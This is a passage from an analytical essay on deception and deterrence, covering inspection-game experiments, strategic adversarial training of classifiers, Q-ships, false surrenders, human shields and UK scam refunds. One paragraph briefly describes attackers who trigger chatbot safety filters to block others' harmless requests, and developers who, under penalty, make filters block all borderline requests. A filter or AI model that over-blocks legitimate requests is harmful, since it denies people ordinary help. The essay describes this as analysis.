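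When a participant had chosen the penalty, enforcers set a higher chance of detection for higher penalties, the opposite of what the inspection game predicts. When a computer had drawn the penalty at random, the chance of detection didn't vary with the penalty. In both cases, potential takers, who could earn money for guessing correctly, guessed about the same chance of detection for every penalty.

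The experiment suggests that a heavier penalty won't make adversaries expect closer scrutiny, so a deployer that has improved its checks may have to tell them, preferably without revealing how the checks work. This result doesn't directly contradict the inspection game, because the experiment's enforcers made their choice after seeing the penalty and were protecting a donation instead of earning a reward for each catch.

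### Bonuses and fines

An authority can also reward honest people instead of punishing dishonest ones. According to *Encouraging compliance* (2014), standard theory predicts that fines for breaking a rule reduce violations, while bonuses for obeying it increase violations. The second prediction makes sense if the inspecting authority pays the bonus whenever it checks an honest person. Checks then become more expensive, so the authority makes fewer of them, as it does when a regulator fines it for checking honest people. In the article's experiment, fines reduced violations.

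Bonuses worked much better in a repeated game. In *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2016) paired 178 people at the University of Nottingham as employers and employees for at least 70 rounds. In each round, the employee chose whether to work or shirk while the employer chose whether to inspect. An employee caught shirking lost that round's wage. For a single round, theory predicts that employers inspect 75% of the time and employees shirk 75% of the time.

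Some employers could also punish or reward the employee after seeing how the round had gone. They could spend up to five points, and each point spent either took three points from the employee or gave the employee three. In some pairs the employer could do this only after an inspection, and in others at any time.

| Employer's extra options | Inspection | Shirking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 46% |
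| Sanctions, only after inspecting | 56% | 29% |
| Rewards, only after inspecting | 76% | 29% |
| Sanctions, at any time | 55% | 29% |
| Rewards, at any time | 32% | 15% |

Rewards that didn't require an inspection worked best, with a third as much shirking as in the basic game and less than half as much inspection. When employers had both options, they relied mainly on rewards.

Punishing employees for shirking seems to have done little to stop them from doing it again. Where sanctions required an inspection, 48% of employees who received the maximum sanction shirked again in the next round, compared with 50% of those caught but not sanctioned. Nosenzo and colleagues conclude that sanctions worked mainly as a threat.

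These results probably apply best to people who deal with the deployer repeatedly and want to keep doing so. An army could offer faster passage to a relief organization whose convoys had been honest for months. A fraudster who opens a new account for every attempt has no such relationship to protect. The employers also learned from their earnings whether the employee had worked, even if they hadn't inspected, but an army that lets a false ambulance through may never find out, and would then reward the deception.

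### Training a classifier against plausible aims

In experiments on classifiers, the adversary is usually a program. The standard defense is *adversarial training*, in which engineers repeatedly alter the training images to fool the model and then train it to label them correctly. The method assumes an opponent who benefits from any mistake the model makes.

*Adversaries with Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) measured the accuracy lost to this assumption on a standard set of small pictures of six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. Attacks could change each color value by at most 8 on a scale of 255. An ordinary model classified 93.1% of unaltered pictures correctly and essentially none under attack. An adversarially trained model correctly classified 79.8% of unaltered pictures and 45.5% of pictures altered by a fully hostile opponent.

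Most real opponents want a particular kind of error. Someone selling used goods online, for example, wants a photo to make the goods look in better condition than they are. Ehrenberg and colleagues therefore also tested opponents with a single goal for each class, such as making every dog look like a truck. The adversarially trained model scored 69.9% on average against these opponents, ranging from 59.8% against the hardest to 77.3% against the easiest.

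Their alternative, *strategic training*, uses the same procedure but trains the model only against attacks that the opponent would want to make. The model then uses less of its limited capacity to prevent mistakes that nobody is trying to cause. When the designer knew the opponent's goals exactly, accuracy against a random sample of single-goal opponents rose from 68.6% to 76.6%. Accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 79.8% to 90.6%, recovering most of what adversarial training had lost.

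A designer will rarely know that much, but knowing roughly what kind of mistake the opponent wanted was often enough. This table compares models when the opponent wants animals classified as vehicles or vehicles classified as animals.

| Training | Unaltered pictures | Opponent who wants cross-category mistakes | Fully hostile opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against every mistake | 79.8% | 67.4% | 45.5% |
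| Against cross-category mistakes only | 85.1% | 73.4% | 33.4% |

The gains were smaller when the opponent wanted mistakes within a category, such as a dog classified as a cat. Attacks cause these mistakes most easily, so adversarial training already concentrates on them. Accuracy against such opponents rose from 49.6% to 52.5%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by about one point. On German road signs, the same type of model gained 6 to 10 points against opponents of either kind.

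Knowing the opponent's aim helps only if it rules out many possible mistakes. In a dataset of 100 classes divided into 20 categories, about 95% of possible mistakes cross a category boundary, so knowing that the opponent wants a cross-category mistake rules out only about 5%. One of the two models tested on this dataset did no better with strategic training against cross-category mistakes than with the standard kind.

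### When the designer guesses wrong

The last column of the table shows that when the designer guesses wrong and the opponent is fully hostile, the model trained only against cross-category mistakes is 12 points less accurate than the adversarially trained one. An opponent who knows what the designer has assumed can do more damage. Ehrenberg and colleagues tested this on another type of model trained against cross-category mistakes, using attacks designed to cause only mistakes within a category. It scored 23.8%, compared with 46.4% for its adversarially trained counterpart.

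A designer can hedge against misjudging the opponent's goal by mixing other goals into the training. This reduced both the damage from a wrong guess and the gains from a right one. Even with maximum mixing, the model did worse than an adversarially trained one against the worst possible single-goal opponent.

Another option is to infer the attacker's goals from past attacks. Ehrenberg and colleagues did this very accurately when they could see exactly how each picture had been altered, but their simulated attackers never tried to hide their goals. An attacker could mislead the designer just as the poacher misleads the ranger by raiding the less valuable area. If it wanted dogs classified as cats, it could spend a few weeks getting them classified as trucks, wait for the designer to retrain the model, and then switch to cats.

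A penalty can also make a correct assumption about adversaries' aims wrong by changing those aims. Suppose an army assumes that its enemies want to disguise launchers as ambulances, and trains its classifier only against that. If a new rule then imposes severe consequences for attacking an ambulance, some enemies may start trying to make ambulances look like launchers, which the classifier wasn't trained to resist.

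A similar reversal can occur with safety filters, which block dangerous requests to a chatbot. Security researchers have shown that an attacker can deliberately trigger a filter so that it blocks other people's harmless requests, whereas developers worry mainly about people who disguise dangerous requests as harmless ones. If regulators penalize a developer only for dangerous answers, the developer has a reason to make the filter block all borderline requests, which probably makes this sabotage easier. Testing a filter only with disguised dangerous requests would not reveal the problem.

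### Adversaries outside the laboratory

The Leipzig experiment assigned the role of thief at random. Real adversaries choose the role, and the ones who stay in it are probably better at it and less easily deterred than the average student. The simulated opponents of Ehrenberg and colleagues also differ from real ones, since attacking takes them no effort, so they attack every picture and never give up. The accuracy figures are therefore better for comparing defenses than for predicting how often a system will fail in use.

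None of these experiments paid the offender more when the inspector was fined, which is the case that matters most for saboteurs. The inspection game can be used to predict what would happen in that case. With the Leipzig payoffs and the high penalty, the theory predicts 50% theft and 20% inspection. Now suppose that inspectors are fined 5 for each theft they miss, and that thieves enjoy the fine as much as receiving 5 themselves.

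An undetected theft is then worth 10 to the thief instead of 5, and a detected one still loses 20. Thieves are indifferent when inspectors check 10/30, or 33%, of the time. Inspectors are indifferent when the theft rate is 5/15, also 33%. So theft falls from 50% to 33% even though thieves have more to gain, because the fine also makes inspectors check more often. The earlier break-even formula gave a more pessimistic answer because it held the chance of success fixed unless the deployer improved its system.

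But this prediction assumes that only the inspector's payoffs affect how often people offend, and the Leipzig participants didn't behave that way. Thieves stole less when theft became less profitable, so they would presumably steal more if it became more profitable. That would work against the effect of the extra vigilance, and existing results don't show which effect would be larger. Researchers could find out by repeating the Leipzig experiment, this time fining inspectors who miss a theft and paying the thief a share of the fine.

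## The historical record of abusing protected status in war

In war, people have abused protected status for much higher stakes than the euro cents in Leipzig, and some did it for years, long enough for the other side to find out and respond. The British Q-ships of the First World War, warships disguised as merchant vessels, are unusually well documented. The German submarines they hunted were in the deployer's position, because the rules of the time required restraint toward merchant ships and the British set out to exploit that restraint.

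### The cruiser rules and the decoys

The *cruiser rules*, also known as prize rules, were customs for warships that met enemy merchant ships. A warship had to order the merchant ship to stop and could fire only if the merchant ship fled or resisted. Before sinking it, the warship had to make sure the crew would be safe. These customs developed in the seventeenth century and suited submarines badly. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the war, a submarine normally had no sailors to spare to run a captured ship and no room for prisoners. It also had to surface to give a warning, which exposed its thin hull to gunfire.

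At first, German commanders followed the rules for attacking merchant ships. In October 1914 the submarine U-17 stopped the *Glitra*, the first British merchant ship lost to a U-boat. The Germans let the crew take to the lifeboats, sank the ship and towed the boats toward land. Surfacing to attack also had practical advantages. A U-boat carried 8 to 12 torpedoes, according to Coder (2000) in *Q-Ships of the Great War*. Torpedoes were expensive and unreliable, while shells for the deck gun were cheap and plentiful.

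On 26 November 1914, Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, asked for a small steamer with two hidden guns to trap a submarine that was sinking ships off Le Havre. The decoys that followed, called Q-ships, relied on the U-boat coming close. A Q-ship sailed alone on an ordinary trade route and usually looked like a shabby cargo steamer too small to be worth a torpedo. When a U-boat appeared, the Q-ship pretended to flee while gradually slowing down. Once the U-boat opened fire, part of the crew took to the lifeboats in a rehearsed panic, sometimes leaving behind a man who yelled to be fetched. The gunners stayed hidden on board, under shellfire if necessary. When the U-boat approached to finish off the apparently abandoned ship, the captain raised the navy's flag, the false walls dropped and the gunners fired at close range.

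Naval custom allowed a warship to sail under a false flag as long as it raised its own before firing, and Additional Protocol I does not change the rules on flags at sea. On land, however, a soldier who posed as a civilian to shoot an approaching enemy would be committing perfidy.

The British were careless about legal formalities at first. In July 1915 the collier *Prince Charles* became the first Q-ship to sink a U-boat unaided, and it flew the merchant flag throughout the fight. Dovkants (2015) recounts that the naval staff then realized they had not commissioned any of the decoys as warships, so the crews were technically pirates under the Hague Convention. The navy hastily corrected this.

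Stewart (2021), in *Pantomime at Sea*, counts 29 Q-ships that entered service in 1915. The total eventually reached about 200, but the ships had most of their success early.

| Period | German orders | Record of the Q-ships |
|---|---|---|
| February to September 1915 | Attacks without warning allowed around Britain, with growing exceptions | About half of all their successes, from June onward |
| Late 1915 to January 1917 | Mostly cruiser rules | Little action in the first winter; 11 Q-ships lost in 1916 |
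| 1917 | Unrestricted attacks from 1 February | Two U-boats sunk in mid-February, none after September; 16 Q-ships lost |
| 1918 | Unrestricted attacks | At most three possible successes |

Coder counts more than 70 duels, fewer than 14 U-boats sunk and about 27 Q-ships lost. Others count about 150 engagements and 60 damaged U-boats. The figures vary partly because nobody knows for certain what sank some of the missing submarines, but by any of these counts Q-ships sank less than a tenth of the U-boats Germany lost.

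The trick gradually stopped working because the crews of U-boats that escaped reported it. In April 1917 the schooner *Prize* damaged U-93 so badly that the U-boat's captain, whom the shelling had knocked overboard, believed his submarine had sunk. The remaining crew got it back to Germany and described the schooner. In August another U-boat sank *Prize*, killing everyone aboard.

By then many captains no longer came close to a ship that looked abandoned. Some torpedoed it without surfacing or shelled it from beyond the range of a decoy's guns. Others approached from directly ahead or astern, where the hidden guns could not easily aim. Some first circled underwater and looked through the periscope for hinges in the ship's sides that would reveal a decoy, which was much safer than surfacing to ask for the ship's papers.

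The Q-ship crews responded by making the disguise more elaborate. They burned tubs of seaweed on deck to make it look as if a shell had hit, and filled their holds with timber so that the ship would float longer after a real hit. The method had at first exploited the enemy's caution about killing civilians, but in 1917 some captains steered into the path of torpedoes, hoping that their ship would survive the hit and that the U-boat would surface to inspect the wreck.

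### The Baralong affair

On 19 August 1915 a U-boat torpedoed the liner *Arabic* and killed 45 civilians, by Dovkants's count. The decoy ship *Baralong*, searching nearby, picked up a distress call from the freighter *Nicosian*, which was carrying mules for the British army. The submarine U-27 was shelling the freighter. *Baralong* approached under an American flag, flying an international signal that it was saving lives, and passed behind the *Nicosian*, out of the submarine's sight. When U-27 came into view, *Baralong* fired 34 shells and sank it in little more than a minute.

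About a dozen Germans survived and swam toward the *Nicosian*. *Baralong*'s captain, Godfrey Herbert, ordered riflemen to fire at them as they climbed aboard, reportedly fearing that they would scuttle the freighter. He then sent marines to find those who had got aboard. Herbert wrote in his report that the marines found six men already mortally wounded by shells. According to the navy's own account, as Dovkants quotes it, the marines shot the Germans "all at sight", believing that the Germans had sunk the *Arabic*. Witnesses also said the U-boat's captain was shot in the water with his hands raised.

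American mule handlers from the *Nicosian* told the story when they got home, and the newspapers printed it. Germany demanded that Britain try the crew for murder. Coder thinks the affair hardened the attitude of U-boat commanders. It also ended whatever secrecy the decoys still had.

The shooting was wrong whether or not the false flag was. Herbert's crew could have sunk U-27 by the same trick and taken the survivors prisoner, as *Prince Charles* had done with 15 men from U-36 a month earlier. Because both happened in the same incident, it is hard to tell how much of the German anger was about the deception itself. Those who suffered the consequences were mostly merchant sailors who had taken no part in any deception.

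### Decoys and unrestricted submarine warfare

Germany twice abandoned the cruiser rules by ordering its submarines to attack without warning, in February 1915 and again in February 1917, and the decoys may have been only part of the reason. Some historians, according to Coder, believe the Q-ships did more harm than good because they gave Germany an excuse for harsher attacks. 1914-1918-online's *Submarines and Submarine Warfare*, by the historian Mark Karau, lists Q-ships among the causes of the first campaign, along with the guns that Britain was openly mounting on merchant ships and its use of neutral flags.

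The dates make it unlikely that Q-ships prompted Germany's first submarine campaign. Germany announced it on 4 February 1915, more than four months before any decoy had sunk a U-boat. Coder writes that the Germans had not commented on Q-ships before the *Baralong* affair. Herwig, in *Total Rhetoric, Limited War*, quotes a December 1914 interview in which Admiral Tirpitz threatened a submarine blockade in response to Britain's attempt to starve Germany. The guns that merchant ships carried openly and the false flags they flew could have influenced the decision, but it is hard to see how Q-ships could have, since they were still secret and had sunk no U-boats.

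U-boat captains also kept surfacing long after the *Baralong* affair had exposed the decoys. Until 1917, they sank most of their victims while surfaced, roughly following the cruiser rules. Arno Spindler, a German admiral, later explained that most captains around England had chosen this method for purely military reasons. The deck gun sank more ships per patrol. The decoys, known as Q-ships, also posed little danger, since German submarines sank 6,394 ships over the whole war and lost fewer than 14 of their own to Q-ships.

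This resembles the case in the game of true and false signs where mimics are too rare for anyone to stop honoring the sign. Britain could not easily produce more Q-ships, because many ships were impossible to disguise and each Q-ship needed a trained crew of 70 to 100 to do work that normally took a handful of merchant sailors.

German restraint followed American pressure much more closely than it did the number of British decoys. After a U-boat sank the liner *Lusitania* in May 1915, the German government secretly told captains to spare passenger ships. After the sinking of the *Arabic*, it suspended the campaign. In 1916, after an attack on the ferry *Sussex*, it promised Washington not to sink merchant ships without warning unless they fled or resisted. The navy gradually broke that promise, and by the end of the year its submarines were again sinking some merchant ships without warning.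 But the prospect of war with the United States, a very heavy penalty for mistaken attacks, had held back the worst attacks for more than a year, even though Britain kept sending out decoys.

The penalty for sinking neutral ships meant that Britain could benefit from German mistakes. In February 1915 Churchill wrote to Walter Runciman, the trade minister, that it was important to attract neutral shipping in the hope of embroiling the United States with Germany. He was hoping to provoke harm, but attracting real neutral ships into dangerous waters deceived nobody. British ships flying the American flag came closer to provoking harm through deception, because each one gave U-boat captains another reason to doubt real American ships.

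The second campaign began when Germany's leaders decided to accept the penalty. Admiral Holtzendorff made the case in a secret letter to the army's commander, *Unrestricted Submarine Warfare* (Holtzendorff, 1916). He estimated that 10.75 million tons of shipping supplied Britain. He expected U-boats free to attack without warning to sink 600,000 tons a month, or 3 million in five months, and to scare away 1.2 million of the 3 million tons of neutral shipping. Britain would then lose 39% of the total. Under the cruiser rules, he expected it to lose 2 million tons in five months, or about 18%.

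More than half of the difference between the two plans therefore came from neutral ships staying away out of fear. Germany would have needed to attack without warning to get this effect even if Britain had never built a decoy. The letter mentions the guns on merchant ships, which Holtzendorff expected to reduce sinkings, but not the hidden guns of Q-ships. Since the letter was secret, he had no obvious reason to leave them out. Herwig's summary of the long memorandum enclosed with the letter doesn't mention them either, and consists of arguments about wheat, coal, timber, prices and the navy's need to prove itself.

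An extract from Admiral Reinhard Scheer's memoir, published on War Times Journal, contains a similar calculation for 1916, predicting 480,000 tons a month around England and 125,000 in the Mediterranean. Herwig adds motives that had less to do with numbers, such as a desire to retaliate against Britain for the hunger its blockade caused and the fear that Germany could not survive another winter of war.

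The decoys probably did increase the danger to merchant crews, though in a smaller way. A U-boat captain who had read the reports on *Baralong* had a reason to use a torpedo where he might once have fired a warning shot. How often this happened is unclear, because after February 1917 captains had orders to attack without warning anyway. Captains also had a reason to save torpedoes, since a U-boat that used them up had to go home early. The record doesn't support the simple story that one side abolished a protection because the other had abused it.

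### False surrender

Fighters have also feigned surrender. This danger is easier for an individual soldier to see, because someone has to walk up to a man with raised hands, whereas a U-boat captain could inspect a steamer from a distance.

In August 1942, on the Pacific island of Guadalcanal, a Japanese prisoner told the US Marines that some of his hungry comrades might surrender. Other Marines reported seeing a white flag. Lieutenant Colonel Frank Goettge led about 25 men to accept the surrender, and Japanese troops killed all but three. The story spread quickly and became a standard reason not to take prisoners. But the Japanese may never have faked a surrender. The white flag was possibly an ordinary Japanese flag hanging so that the red disc didn't show.

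Other deceptions did happen. Some wounded Japanese soldiers hid grenades and set them off when Americans came to help. American troops often shot men who were trying to surrender, which gave Japanese soldiers another reason to fight to the death. As honest surrenders became rarer, each one looked more suspicious. In the terms of the signs game, there were fewer genuine signs, so it took fewer fakes to make the sign unreliable.

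Deception was not the only reason so few Japanese soldiers were taken prisoner. Japanese training treated surrender as a disgrace, and racial hatred was intense on both sides. The historian Niall Ferguson puts the ratio of Japanese prisoners to Japanese dead at about 1 to 100 in late 1944. American commanders wanted prisoners to question, so they pressed their troops to take them and dropped leaflets explaining how to surrender. By the middle of 1945, the ratio had risen to about 1 to 7. According to one wartime intelligence report, soldiers had to be promised ice cream and three days' leave before they would bring prisoners in alive. The Japanese position was also collapsing by then, so the leaflets and rewards can't explain the whole increase, but the distrust was at least partly reversible.

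American officials reported false surrenders again in Iraq. They said that on 23 March 2003, near Nasiriyah, Iraqi fighters showed a white flag and then opened fire on Marines. Lieutenant General John Abizaid said that American troops would be more cautious as a result. Eighteen Marines died in the fighting around the city that day, but it is uncertain how many died because of the trick, since a later investigation could not establish whether enemy fire or an American aircraft had killed ten of them. Early reports of deception in battle are often uncertain in this way, because people accept treachery more readily than a mistake by their own side.

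Six days later, a bomber in a taxi killed four American soldiers at a checkpoint near Najaf. Two days after that, soldiers from the same division fired on a van that failed to stop and killed at least seven women and children. The bombing surely made the soldiers more afraid of approaching cars, but a reporter at the scene heard their captain shout that they had fired the warning shot too late, so bad procedure was also to blame.

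Real surrenders continued, and coalition forces took several thousand prisoners during the invasion. Leaflets dropped beforehand had told Iraqi units to show a white flag, park their vehicles in squares, stow their artillery for travel and gather at least a kilometer away from the vehicles. A unit that did all this could no longer mount much of an ambush, so the Americans could trust it without relying on the flag. A lone soldier in a street had no equally convincing way to surrender.

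### The Red Cross in Colombia

Some abuses of protected status hurt almost nobody at the time. On 2 July 2008, Colombian soldiers flew into the jungle posing as members of an invented humanitarian organization. They persuaded FARC guerrillas to put fifteen hostages, including the politician Ingrid Betancourt and three American contractors, on a helicopter that the guerrillas believed was going to another camp. Once in the air, the soldiers overpowered the two guerrillas who had come along, and nobody fired a shot.

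One of the soldiers wore the Red Cross emblem. President Álvaro Uribe admitted this two weeks later, saying that the man had been nervous and had acted against orders, and apologized to the International Committee of the Red Cross. In August, Colombian television broadcast footage suggesting that the soldier had worn it from the start of the operation. The Red Cross responded that the images, if authentic, showed improper use of its emblem, which the law forbids in both internal and international wars.

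The operation worked because, earlier that year, the guerrillas had handed hostages to real Red Cross delegates who arrived by helicopter. By imitating those missions, the army was eroding trust that other people had earned, and losing that trust would have harmed medics, negotiators and the hostages still in the jungle. The government freed fifteen hostages and had to apologize. Given that outcome, it isn't surprising that someone thought misusing the emblem was worth the risk.

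The guerrillas still trusted the Red Cross enough to release six more hostages to it in February 2009, which it collected in Brazilian helicopters. They wanted to keep a neutral go-between so they could get publicity and political credit for releasing people. They also didn't have to rely on the emblem alone, because they could recognize the delegates and had dealt with the organization for years.

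### An unmarked plane in the Caribbean

In a more recent case, the military that reportedly used a disguise was much stronger than its target. Savage, Schmitt and colleagues reported in *US attacked narco-boat with aircraft that looked like a civilian plane* that the Pentagon had used a secret aircraft painted to look civilian to attack an alleged drug-smuggling boat on 2 September 2025. The strike killed 11 people. According to a Washington Post report carried in the Daily Herald as *US plane used in boat strike was made to look like civilian*, the munitions came from a launch tube inside the plane, so no weapons were visible. But FLYING's *Pentagon Used Disguised Aircraft to Strike Alleged Drug Boat* describes the paint as military gray without markings.

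Whether this was perfidy depends partly on what the people in the boat believed. Human Rights Watch's *New Questions on September US Boat Strike* (2026) recounts that officials told the Times the plane flew low enough for those aboard the boat to see it. The boat then reportedly turned back toward Venezuela. If the crew did so because they feared an attack, the disguise had not won their trust. *Perfidious planes?* (2026), a commentary on a Duke University site, argues that sources in the Times's earlier reporting contradict a finding of perfidy.

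JusticeInfo's *US disguised military aircraft used in boat strikes* mentions two survivors who appeared to wave after the first strike. A second strike killed them. They may have mistaken the plane for a civilian one that could help, or they may have been trying to surrender.

Perfidy is a crime only in armed conflict, and many lawyers reject the Trump administration's position that the United States is in one with drug smugglers. If those lawyers are right, the killings would be unlawful however the plane was painted.

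The Pentagon maintains that its aircraft comply with the law, but FLYING reports that the military has since switched to clearly marked aircraft for these strikes. Lawyers may have objected, or the disguise may never have been essential against small boats with no air defenses. In either case, the military gain from an unmarked plane seems small. The crews of real civilian planes would be in danger if smugglers or foreign armies came to suspect those planes of carrying missiles.

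### Human shields

Human shields need separate treatment because they involve real civilians and require no deception. Even a system that perfectly identified every person in a building would leave its operator to decide whether to strike.

In May 1995, after NATO aircraft bombed an ammunition depot, Bosnian Serb forces seized several hundred UN peacekeepers and chained some of them to likely targets. NATO stopped bombing. The Serbs released the peacekeepers over the following weeks, and the UN moved its troops out of exposed positions during the summer. When NATO began a much larger bombing campaign in late August, the Serbs no longer had the same shields within reach. The May episode clearly shows that shielding can work. The August campaign suggests that potential shields can sometimes be moved out of reach, which avoids having to decide how much weight to give their lives.

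Regular armies have also used civilians as shields. Israeli soldiers used to send Palestinian residents ahead of them to the doors of suspected militants, until Israel's High Court ruled the practice unlawful in 2005. The soldiers were protecting themselves during an arrest, so the shield worked only if the militant inside was unwilling to shoot a neighbor.

In Mosul, Iraq, the Islamic State forced civilians to stay near its fighters. On 17 March 2017 an American aircraft bombed a building to kill two snipers on it, and at least 105 civilians died. The American investigation concluded that the bomb had set off explosives that the Islamic State had placed inside. Later that month a military spokesman, Colonel Joseph Scrocca, described a different tactic from shielding. He said fighters were smuggling civilians into buildings unseen to bait the coalition into attacking, so that they could profit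 from the outcry.

If Scrocca was right, this was a clear case of provoked harm, because hiding civilians from the enemy defeats their use as a shield but makes sense for fighters who want them killed. But the claim came from the side that had just killed more than a hundred people and had an obvious interest in blaming the enemy. Fighters might also hide civilians' movements for other reasons, such as keeping their own positions secret. In Humphreys's model, discussed earlier, fighters mingle with civilians to draw fire only under fairly narrow conditions.

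The law bans using human shields, but under Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, one side's violation doesn't release the other from its duties to civilians. An attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The dispute is over whether shields should count fully in that comparison.

Those who favor discounting harm to human shields argue that giving it full weight rewards the crime. A commander could make a missile launcher illegal to attack by surrounding it with enough prisoners, and other commanders would copy the tactic. The legal scholar Yoram Dinstein has argued that the proportionality assessment should allow for the fact that shielding itself drives up casualties. The Pentagon's 2015 law of war manual similarly warned that letting shields prohibit attacks might perversely encourage their use. A 2016 revision made clear that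 commanders must take shields into account.

Opponents, including the legal philosopher Adil Haque, reply that people forced to stand next to a target have done nothing to lose their protection. They also doubt that giving less weight to the deaths of human shields would deter anyone, because the person who decides to use shields is not the one who dies.

A small example illustrates the disagreement about deterrence. Suppose a commander will bomb a target worth 10 unless the expected civilian deaths count for at least 10, and a strike would kill every human shield. The defenders need 10 shields if each life counts as 1, and 20 if each counts as one half.

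The discount's effect depends on how easily the defenders can find more people. If they can gather 20, the target is as safe as before, but twice as many civilians are in danger if anything goes wrong. If they can find only 15, the discount counts them as 7.5 and the strike kills them all, whereas under the full count the commander would hold back and nobody would die. The defenders will give up shielding only if they expect the strike and care about losing the target, the civilians or their own reputation. Fighters who want an outcry would welcome the discount because it makes a strike more likely.

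A discount could deter shielding by defenders who know the rule, believe the attacker will act on it and can't easily find more civilians to use as shields. There seems to be no good historical test of how common such defenders are. Armies rarely reveal how they weigh civilian deaths, and the groups that use shields most often fight in cities, where they can draw on hundreds of thousands of people. A discount therefore seems to me more likely to mainly kill more civilians than to protect them.

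### Protections that held, and one that failed

Cases like these are a biased sample. A hostage rescue or a disguised warship leads to investigations, books and medals, whereas a U-boat captain who lets a hospital ship pass leaves at most a line in a log. Some successful deceptions are also missing because the victims never discovered them. A collection of abuses therefore can't show how often people exploit a protection, or whether a heavier penalty would make more of them try. It can show that a particular response is possible. Where the record is detailed enough, the order of events can also rule out an explanation, such as the idea that successful decoys caused the campaign of February 1915. Learning more than this requires studying protections that both sides had chances to abuse and mostly didn't.

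*Victim or Participant?* (Gibson 1991) judges that all sides respected hospital ships well even in the worst days of the Second World War, and that most violations were unintentional. During the First World War, however, *U-boat Atrocities* recounts that Germany declared in early 1917 that it had "conclusive proof" of British misuse of hospital ships. In June 1918 a U-boat sank the Canadian hospital ship *Llandovery Castle* and then fired on the lifeboats, killing 234 people in all. The U-boat's captain had wrongly accused the ship of carrying American airmen. Suspicion of abuse could therefore lead to deadly attacks, or at least supply a pretext for them, even when no abuse had occurred.

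Hospital ships still had advantages over merchant ships. A 1907 Hague convention required governments to paint their hospital ships white with a colored band and give the enemy the ships' names. The enemy could stop and search the ships and put an official on board. When the German accusations threatened the system in the Mediterranean, Spain supplied neutral officers to sail on the ships and vouch for them. A captain who doubted a hospital ship therefore had options other than trusting its markings or sinking it.

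Honoring a hospital ship's protection was also safe for a U-boat. It could leave the ship alone by staying underwater and going elsewhere, whereas the cruiser rules required it to surface within range of any guns a merchant ship might be hiding. A false hospital ship could carry troops past a submarine but could not easily lure it into an ambush. Each side also had its own wounded at sea and risked losing protection for them if it attacked or misused hospital ships.

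In 1900 the US Supreme Court ruled that the navy had acted unlawfully in capturing two Cuban fishing boats, relying on a custom, which it traced back to the fifteenth century, that protected coastal fishing boats from capture. A 1907 Hague treaty adopted this custom and forbade governments to use the boats for military purposes while the boats kept their peaceful appearance.

Fishing boats did not stay safe for long in the First World War, though their crews fared much better. Gibson counts 561 British fishing vessels lost in the war, most of them to German boarding parties with explosive charges. In the western Atlantic in 1918, U-boats sank 35 fishing vessels and let every crew leave first, but they often attacked merchant ships without warning. Gibson found no evidence in British records of attacks meant to kill fishermen.

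This restraint continued despite abuse by both sides. In 1915 Britain used trawlers as bait, some with hidden guns and some towing a submerged submarine that could release the tow cable and attack. In August 1918 a U-boat crew captured the Canadian trawler *Triumph*, armed it and used it to approach five schooners. The schooners' crews recognized it as a local boat, and one skipper thought the order to stop was a joke. Such abuses were few compared with the size of the fishing fleets, and a U-boat far from enemy patrols risked little by sending over a boarding party.

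Aircraft helped erode the wartime protection of fishing vessels. By the Second World War, a submarine that stayed on the surface near a coast could be attacked almost without warning, and pilots could hardly tell a trawler dragging a net from one sweeping mines. In February 1940 German commanders took measures against badly lit fishing vessels, which they suspected of being bait, and that year Britain began arming its fishing fleet against air attack. No single deception caused the protection to collapse. Each side took steps that made sense to it, and together those steps left very little of the protection.

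The US Navy tried to preserve what remained of fishing boats' immunity from attack. In September 1941, a fleet owner in Rhode Island offered to let the navy put radios on his trawlers so that they could report what they saw. The navy refused, saying that radios would violate the Hague rules and end any immunity the boats might still expect. The following May, a U-boat shelled the unarmed trawler *Foam* off Nova Scotia and kept firing after the trawler's skipper had stopped. The navy's refusal could protect fishermen only if German captains knew about it, and they could not tell by sight which trawlers were reporting to the navy.

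## Civilian systems whose operators pay for being fooled

Armies often don't know how many times the enemy has fooled them, but British banks have a much better idea, because defrauded customers ask for their money back and a regulator collects the figures. Payment fraud is therefore the best available test of what happens when operators start paying for successful deceptions. Records of data extortion and of tricks played on driverless cars are much sparser, but some of the adversaries there gain from the operator's losses, unlike ordinary fraudsters.

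### Britain's reimbursement rule

In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a fraudster persuades an account holder to send money, for example to buy a car that doesn't exist. The payment passes every identity check because the real account holder is making it. The bank's monitoring software has to detect the scam from the amount, the recipient and the customer's habits, and letting the payment through is a case of mistaken restraint.

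Since 7 October 2024, UK payment firms have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment (APP) scams, up to £85,000 per claim. According to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned, the sending firm normally refunds the victim within five business days, and the receiving firm pays half. The sending firm may deduct up to £100, and it may refuse customers who took too little care, unless they were vulnerable. The rule doesn't cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or transfers between two accounts at the same firm.

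This was a smaller change for the big banks, because by 2022 a voluntary code already covered about 90% of relevant transactions. In 2023, the code's members refunded 68% of their customers' losses, against 17% at other firms. But hardly any firm had previously paid for receiving stolen money, so the rule gave all of them a new reason to look for fraudsters among their own account holders.

Frontier Economics compared the last nine months of 2023 with the first year of the rule. Adjusted for seasonal peaks, the value of scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The table shows some other changes, measured over periods that differ slightly by row.

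| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Scam losses per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
| Share of losses refunded | 54% | 65% |
| Yearly losses to scams with payments abroad | £21 million | £60 million |
| Yearly scam cases within a single bank | under 2,000 | nearly 18,000 |
| Suspected false claims per quarter, 18 firms | 1,500 | 2,600 |

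### Did the rule cause the fall?

The rule applied to every firm on the same day, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. The best evidence of the rule's effect is that fraud fell most at the firms it cost most. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their total payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%. The five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%, and some didn't cut it at all.

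Part of this gap would probably have appeared anyway, because a firm with an unusually bad 2023 would tend to return toward normal, and firms with weak controls had the most room to improve. Still, the worst firms had been receiving 25 to 40 times as much scam money per pound as the best, which is hard to explain by one bad year.

Interviews support this. One firm outside the voluntary code told Frontier Economics that the rule was "the main driver behind the investment" in its new controls, which included machine-learning models and the ability to hold risky payments. Its losses were about 50% below its forecast. Firms that had already been refunding customers mostly said the rule sped up existing plans.

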